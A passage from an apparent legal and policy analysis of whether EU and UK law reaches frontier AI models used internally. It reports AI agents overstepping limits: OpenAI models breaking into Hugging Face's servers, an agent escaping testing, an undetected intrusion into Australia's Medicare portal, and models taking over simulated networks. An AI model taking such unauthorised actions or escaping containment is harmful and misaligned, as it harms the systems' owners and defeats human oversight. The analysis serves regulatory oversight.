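| The provider places a system on the market | It makes the system available in the EU for use in its own business | Few people would call this a "market", and the term would then mean almost the same as putting into service |
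| A deployer in the EU uses a system | Staff in an EU office use it, wherever the developer built it | The user has to be in the EU |
| Somebody uses a system's output in the EU | Staff in the EU use research results that the system produced abroad | Results that stay abroad do not count |

The second route has some support in EU texts. Pistillo points out that a 2023 EU regulation counts a trader's use of goods in its own business as a commercial activity. The Commission's guidelines also list a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing a model on the market.

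All four routes concern systems, while the duties to test for dangerous capabilities and prevent theft belong to the providers of models. To connect the two, Pistillo relies on recital 97, which says that when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Developers nearly always do this before their staff use a model for serious work, because a model needs tools and permissions to run experiments or change code. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

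One weakness in Pistillo's argument is that it relies on Recital 97, and a recital cannot create a duty on its own. Another is that Recital 97 exempts "purely internal processes" from the duties for models if they are not essential to a product or service for third parties and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exception only in a footnote. The Commission's published position on internal use follows the exception closely.

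Whether the Act covers a model used internally therefore depends largely on what counts as "essential". A model that sorts Larkmoor's expense claims is not essential to anything Larkmoor sells, but one that writes most of the code for Larkmoor's next commercial model probably is, if Larkmoor could not finish the product without it. No court has ruled on this. The Commission told MLex only that internal use "might" amount to placing a model on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

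### Science or product development?

Even if one of these routes works, a developer could claim Article 2(6)'s exemption for scientific research, because most of what it does with its strongest internal models is research of some kind.

Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrow. The words "specifically" and "sole" suggest that the developer must build the model for science and use it for nothing else. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which loses its exemption once the developer puts the resulting system into service.

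The Act doesn't define scientific research or product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows definitions from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research develops a product or improves a production process, and can happen in a full-scale factory. Pistillo takes two criteria from these definitions, the scale of the work and its purpose.

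By these criteria, a small model counts as science if researchers train it to have a hidden objective so that they can practise detecting it. So does a model built to help researchers understand how neural networks compute. A system counts as product development if it makes the developer's chips run more efficiently or improves the training of the developer's next model.

Pistillo admits that neither criterion is reliable. Some pure science is done on a huge scale, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Purpose is also hard to determine. An internal model at Larkmoor might discover a new way for neural networks to learn, which Larkmoor publishes as science in March and uses to train a commercial model in June. Unlike REACH, the GDPR interprets scientific research broadly in its recitals, which include privately funded research and technological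 development. A developer's lawyers would presumably cite the GDPR and leave the Commission to cite REACH.

Pistillo concludes that the Act does not cover research and testing before anyone puts a model into use. In his reading, the Act applies once the developer puts the model into use in a system, even if only for its own staff, unless the developer built and uses it purely for science. He considers this the most coherent reading of the text but accepts that the question remains open.

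On this reading, too, the July tests could fall outside the Act, because a company that was only testing an agent had not yet deployed it, even internally. That would change if the company's European staff were already using the same model for their daily work, which the AI Office could find out by asking the company.

### In California, in Paris, and on sale six months later

Larkmoor has a new model, trained with more than 10^25 operations, that it does not sell. Its engineers in San Francisco use it to write code and run experiments. All the results stay in California, so none of Pistillo's routes clearly applies. The output rule might apply if some of the code the model wrote went into a product for European customers, but it would impose only the duties for systems. To impose the safety duties, the Commission would have to argue that internal use in California places a model on the European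 market because it is essential to a product sold there.

Larkmoor then opens an office in Paris, where ten engineers use the same model through a connection to California. Larkmoor has now supplied a system for its own use in the EU. If Pistillo is right about recital 97, and the use is essential to a product, Larkmoor must meet the full safety duties even though it has never released the model to customers.

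Larkmoor can easily avoid the EU requirements by cutting off its Paris office's access to the model. If each of the ten engineers there costs $300,000 a year and gets half as much done without the model, Larkmoor loses $1.5 million a year. Suppose testing and documenting the internal model for the EU would cost $6 million a year, a tenth of what Larkmoor already spends on such work for the model it sells. Cutting off the Paris office would then save $4.5 million a year, and the engineers in San Francisco would use the model as before. A rule that applies only because ten engineers in Paris use the model therefore gives the EU little influence over how Larkmoor runs its laboratory.

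The Commission has more influence if Larkmoor uses the model internally for six months and then sells it in Europe. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 was available inside the company for about that long before its release in 2023. Larkmoor must notify the Commission soon after it knows that training will cross the threshold, so the AI Office may learn of the model well before the public does. But the report on the model's risks is due only at release, after Larkmoor's staff have relied on the model for six months and anyone who wanted to steal it has had the same time to try.

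If the model broke into another company's servers in the second month, Larkmoor would have to consider that incident in its risk assessment before selling the model in the EU. But it could decide not to sell there, so a provider's duties during development would depend on a decision it makes later. A more serious incident would also give the provider a stronger reason to keep the model out of the EU.

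### Stronger models than the ones on sale

A frontier model can cause harm, and be very useful to its developer, before anyone buys it, so a law that starts at the point of sale suits it less well than most products. A faulty toaster, for example, endangers few people while it is still in the factory, and it earns the manufacturer nothing until it is sold. Lagodinsky told MLex that the risk from a model arises with "technological availability", not when a developer makes the model available to the public.

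One of the most valuable internal uses is building the next model. In 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent based on its Gemini models. It improved Google's data centres, its chip designs and the training of the models behind AlphaEvolve itself. The worry is that each generation could help to build a stronger one so quickly that people can no longer understand or check the result. The Code of Practice recognises the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so signatories have to consider it for the models they place on the market. But as Pistillo observes, developers do this research with internal models, so testing only the released ones could miss the danger.

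A developer's strongest model may be one it does not sell. Pistillo notes that AI researchers commonly expect the models developers use internally to be the most capable of their time, and that a developer may never release such a model. MLex reports that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased.

The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model has no effect if the model was never on sale. It can impose fines only for a breach of the Act, and the developer would dispute that there was one. A stricter test for release might make matters worse if it led a developer to keep a model internal and use it without outside supervision.

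Virkkunen has said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to Inside IT. If a company followed that advice, European customers would be safer from misuse of the model, but the company could still use it internally.

The EU still has indirect influence over internal models, because a developer that uses one to build a product usually wants to sell that product in Europe. Under the Code, a signatory's report on a model must describe how the company has used that model to develop or evaluate others, and the development plans in the report must cover any use of other AI. The AI Office may therefore learn something about an internal model from the report on one that is for sale. It would not learn this from a company that stopped releasing new models, though that company would need another source of money for computing.

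### California names internal use

California's SB 53 explicitly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, and to send regular summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office. A developer cannot avoid these duties by delaying a release or by cutting off a Paris office's access to the model.

California could write such a rule well within its jurisdiction, since many of the developers have their offices and staff in the state. The rule is also modest, because a developer largely decides for itself how to manage the risk and SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Neither law would cover Larkmoor's new model if it is too small for SB 53 and never on the market in Europe, which may be the case.

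American authorities have also used older laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. A nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit, according to Bot Mutiny. A law against breaking into computers does not depend on whether the model was on sale, but a court may have to decide whether a company is liable for a break-in that none of its staff ordered.

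### Should the EU change its law?

Lagodinsky wants the Commission to explain quickly how it interprets the testing exemption. He says lawmakers will need to update the Act if the exemption is as broad as Scannell thinks. He believes the Act should otherwise be adequate for frontier models, though developers may have to reduce some risks before a formal launch.

Scannell considers the Act plainly inadequate for frontier models, especially on cybersecurity. One of his reasons, that the AI Office can at most impose fines, is wrong because Article 93 also provides for restricting and recalling models. His criticism is stronger on testing, where the Act gives the Office little to restrict.

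The simplest amendment would copy California by naming internal use in Article 2. Lawmakers could also limit the Article 2(8) exemption to models that stay inside their test environment, so a developer would lose it if its agent escaped. This would settle the argument over Hugging Face, but the law would still apply only after an escape, so the EU would have to regulate testing to prevent one.

In June, before the incidents, Virkkunen said the Act did not need updating for AI agents because its rules are technology-neutral and already cover them, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). But a rule can cover every kind of agent and still not apply to agents in testing. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those arguing for industry-led safety standards. Such standards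 could cover internal models without any dispute about jurisdiction, but the AI Office could not fine a company for ignoring them.

There are also practical reasons not to amend the Act again. The last amendment took eight months from proposal to law, about as long as some frontier models stay current. Reopening the Act would give its opponents in Washington and in industry a chance to weaken other parts of it. A favourable court ruling on the July incidents could give the Commission much of what it wants without new legislation, though a defeat would make the gap in the law obvious.

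A model that Larkmoor uses only in San Francisco would be difficult to cover even with a well-drafted amendment. If Larkmoor sells other models in Europe, the EU could make safe internal use a condition of those sales. This would extend the EU's territorial reach but keep a link to its market. If Larkmoor sold nothing there, the EU would be regulating an American company's conduct in America, and it would have no lawful way to send inspectors to check.

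Some of the Act's supporters are therefore seeking international measures as well. The open letter that asked EU leaders to enforce the Act fully also asked them to support an international "Technology Stability Board" for AI, which Canada has proposed. Virkkunen is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and has said that incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and are likely to recur, according to Uuk. In November the Commission hoped that the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections would make a global agreement easier. An agreement without the American government would exclude most of the companies whose internal models it was meant to cover.

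## September to December 2026: Britain debates a law of its own

Unlike the EU, Britain had no dedicated AI law to argue about after the attack on Hugging Face. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting rules covered such incidents and whether developers' voluntary commitments were still enough. Ten days later, MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI patchy and confused in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). They objected that large developers can pass liability on to the firms that use their systems.

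Narayan avoided committing either way. He told Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). At Labour's autumn conference he was more dismissive, and said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI that surpasses human control), because the country lacked the power and data centres to build it and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal.

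Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that copies their work without a licence, but that is not a ban on training. Narayan's argument also concerns only models trained in Britain, and British customers mostly use models from elsewhere.

### The October security plans

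On 12 October Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which he said would help protect organisations from AI-powered attacks and from AI systems that get out of control. The amendments would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and the review of serious incidents, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would also work on ways to contain runaway agents. Ministers would use frontier models to look for weaknesses in government systems, where similar exercises had already found more than 400 software flaws.

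Most of this protects Britain from dangerous models without changing how anyone builds them. The reporting rules could be an exception, depending on who has to report. If that is only hospitals and power companies, officials won't learn of a break-in until the victim notices and reports it. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks made a similar point, adding that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to detect and disclose. Requiring OpenAI to report the intrusion would have shortened the delay only if OpenAI knew what its agent had done.

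### The committee's ten gaps

Byrne's committee began its inquiry the next day. It heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November. Seven of its eleven members belong to the governing party.

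The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety and wants the government to address all of them. Seven directly concern foreign developers.

| Gap | Britain now | The EU now |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models before release | AISI needs the developer's permission | The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access, but its powers before release are disputed |
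| Independent checks on safety claims | Voluntary | Signatories to the Code need outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Internal use, training and containment | No controls | Disputed |
| Safety evidence before release | No duty | The Code requires a report, or at least reasons, by the day of release |
| Incident reporting | No general duty, but ministers plan new rules | Required for models with systemic risk |
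| Power to stop a model | None based on dangerous capabilities | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| Releases that nobody can reverse | No special safeguards | Full safety duties above 10^25 operations, but no way to recall copies |

The committee recommends targeted legislation for known risks and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. A targeted rule would require Larkmoor to hand its model to AISI by a certain date. Compliance would be easy to check, but the rule may be out of date in two years. The duty would let Larkmoor choose its method and hold it responsible for the result. It would last longer, but a British court would have to decide what a careful developer in San Francisco should have done, probably after the harm had happened.

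Britain is better placed than most EU countries to regulate internal use, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A British rule on internal models would apply to a frontier developer's main office rather than to a small branch office. But the rule would also give Google a reason to move its most sensitive work to California.

The committee praises AISI but argues that voluntary cooperation guarantees little. A developer can withhold a new model or keep an incident to itself. If AISI and the developer disagree about whether a model is safe, the developer has no obligation to act.

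On 1 December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over the hardest of its simulated company networks, in five hours according to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026). The conditions favoured the models, since AISI tested them without safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, such a result might lead a regulator to ask for stronger safeguards. Both models were already on sale. AISI could publish its findings and advise OpenAI, but no British official could order OpenAI to change or withdraw the models because of the result.

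OpenAI itself had rated both models' hacking abilities "Critical", so the tester and the company broadly agreed about the danger. The committee is more worried about cases where the two disagree.

### Burnham's principles and Reynolds's objection

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, seemed to move towards the committee's position on 30 November. He told senior MPs that AISI had written to him the day before, warning that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. AISI stressed that it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

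Burnham proposed four principles, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Humans should stay in control of AI, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. The experts might work inside the laboratories. Burnham said people at the leading developers, including Anthropic, had told him that intervention was needed. Byrne had just complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about its safety work. If Byrne is right, a company that consents to independent checks can still decide what the public reads.

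On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, said developers should let independent researchers examine advanced models before release. She compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine and said it should cover open-weight models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). She also contrasted AISI's £80 million a year with the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year. That is £1 for AISI for every £25,000 or more spent on AI, although most of a data centre's cost has little to do with safety.

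The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty the next day, saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear, Corbett reports in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026). Reynolds told the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models, which it needs for its own defence. He thought having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Constantin, citing the Guardian, reports a narrower worry among officials that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator.

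Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law, since Britain already regulates foreign websites and foreign users of personal data, and the EU likewise bases its duties for models on their sale there. His own committee's report describes most frontier developers as beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach, which is true of their laboratories, but the UK can still regulate their British sales. Reynolds, however, was predicting that developers would respond to such a law by not selling in Britain, not disputing that Parliament could pass one.

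Reynolds also conflated two kinds of law. A British statute could do little to slow a race between American and Chinese companies. A duty to let AISI test a model before it goes on sale in Britain would have a narrower aim, and developers could meet it without slowing their research.

### Would developers leave?

Britain has about 70 million people, less than a sixth of the EU's population, so a threat to close its market is weaker than the EU's, though how much weaker depends on what the law requires.

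Suppose Larkmoor releases three models a year, and British law requires AISI to test each for four weeks before it goes on sale there. Helping AISI costs Larkmoor $3 million per model. If it launches in Britain four weeks later than elsewhere, it also loses up to $4 million per model from its $50 million in yearly British earnings. The total is at most $21 million a year, so Larkmoor stays in Britain. But British customers spend twelve weeks of the year without its newest model.

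Late releases are therefore a more realistic danger than the loss of access that Reynolds described, but they are avoidable. The EU Code already suggests at least 20 business days, which is also four weeks, for most safety tests. If Larkmoor gave AISI the model while running those tests, the British launch would not have to be late. Larkmoor would worry more about a power to stop sales, because other governments might copy a British ban.

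Experience elsewhere offers little support for Reynolds's view. No leading developer appears to have left the EU over the AI Act's testing duties, and other laws caused most of the delays in releasing products there. Tencent excluded the EU from the licences of several models, but it also excluded Britain, which had no testing duty.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the EU duties that developers have tolerated came with access to a much larger market than Britain's, and Britain would be asking for something more intrusive. The evidence also comes from a period when the Commission had not yet forced anyone to hand over a model.

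Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, argues that it is time to require governments to test the most advanced models before release. Microsoft may not welcome a separate test in every country, however, and it asks governments to align their testing. It also sells other developers' models through its cloud service, so it may find such a rule easier to recommend than they do. Still, Reynolds can hardly assume that American companies would treat any testing law as a reason to leave.

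### What AISI could lose

The officials' worry about losing early access is harder to dismiss. AISI receives unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards, partly because it cannot punish their developers. A developer that expected its test results to reach a regulator might send the model later, share fewer details or bring lawyers to meetings.

A law tied to British sales would not give AISI everything it now gets voluntarily. A duty to test models before selling them in Britain would not have covered Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release, so AISI would still have needed Anthropic's goodwill to test it. Parliament could limit the damage to that goodwill by keeping AISI separate from the regulator and restricting what AISI may pass on. The regulator would then know less and might have to order its own tests.

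But Britain's current access is not secure either. The American export order of June took two leading models offline worldwide for 18 days, as Rasser notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). The Trump administration had also blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models, according to Muncaster. Britain had not provoked this interruption by passing a law, and a law would not have prevented it. By 12 October AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

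Voluntary access has still produced results, including fixes to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards and the warning that Burnham read to MPs. But the public doesn't know how often voluntary access has failed, which makes it harder to judge. In 2024 an earlier Commons committee asked the government to name the models AISI could not get access to and to say whether developers had refused to make changes, Computer Weekly reported. Without that information, neither Reynolds nor Byrne can show how much Britain would risk by legislating or how much it is missing now.

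The case for a narrow duty of access looks stronger than the case against, because the duty would burden developers little and would cover those least willing to give access voluntarily. A power to stop sales would close a more serious gap, but it is the part most likely to make developers cautious with AISI.

### Using the EU's market

Britain could reduce the cost of its rules by asking for what developers already produce for the EU. Parliament could require any developer that sells a frontier model in Britain to send AISI the safety report it sends to the AI Office, on the same day. This would cost Larkmoor almost nothing, and the company would be foolish to give up $50 million a year to avoid it. Companies that have not signed the Code would have to send whatever other evidence they use to show compliance with the Act.

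AISI would gain information but no power to act on it. Britain could go further and recognise the Commission's decisions, so that a model withdrawn from the EU market also came off sale in Britain. A British order would then have more force, because the same decision would apply in the larger EU market. However, Britain would have no vote on the rules, would face the same uncertainty about internal models, and could be drawn into the EU's disputes with Washington.

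The EU would also benefit from cooperation, because the AI Office is short of testers. The committee hopes Britain can export AI assurance (services that test and check AI systems), and developers would have more reason to buy these services if the AI Office accepted the results. But neither side can count on the other's access to models. A developer that gives AISI a model in confidence, for example, has not agreed to share the findings with the Commission.

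### The 2027 G20 presidency

Ministers have chosen to focus on an international agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the EU, for 2027. Burnham plans to use the presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on technical standards, transparency and independent verification. The committee wants a global convention on AI safety and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one.

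An agreement that included the United States and China would answer Reynolds's objection, because a developer could not escape testing by leaving Britain. It could also cover internal models, which American and Chinese authorities can inspect at home. Narayan has suggested that Britain could use its experience in chip design to develop ways to verify that AI systems follow the rules.

The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. The United States and China, whose developers matter most, could each weaken the text or refuse to sign it. The United States declined to sign even the general declaration in Paris in 2025. A convention could be binding, but only on countries that ratified it, and ratification usually takes years.

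Business Quarter reports that Burnham has kept open the option of introducing British protections before the talks end. Parliament could prepare for this by passing a duty of access that ministers would bring into force only if the negotiations failed. This would give developers time to adjust and Britain something to bargain with. The threat would be less believable, however, because the business secretary has just told the BBC that carrying it out might hurt Britain more than the developers.
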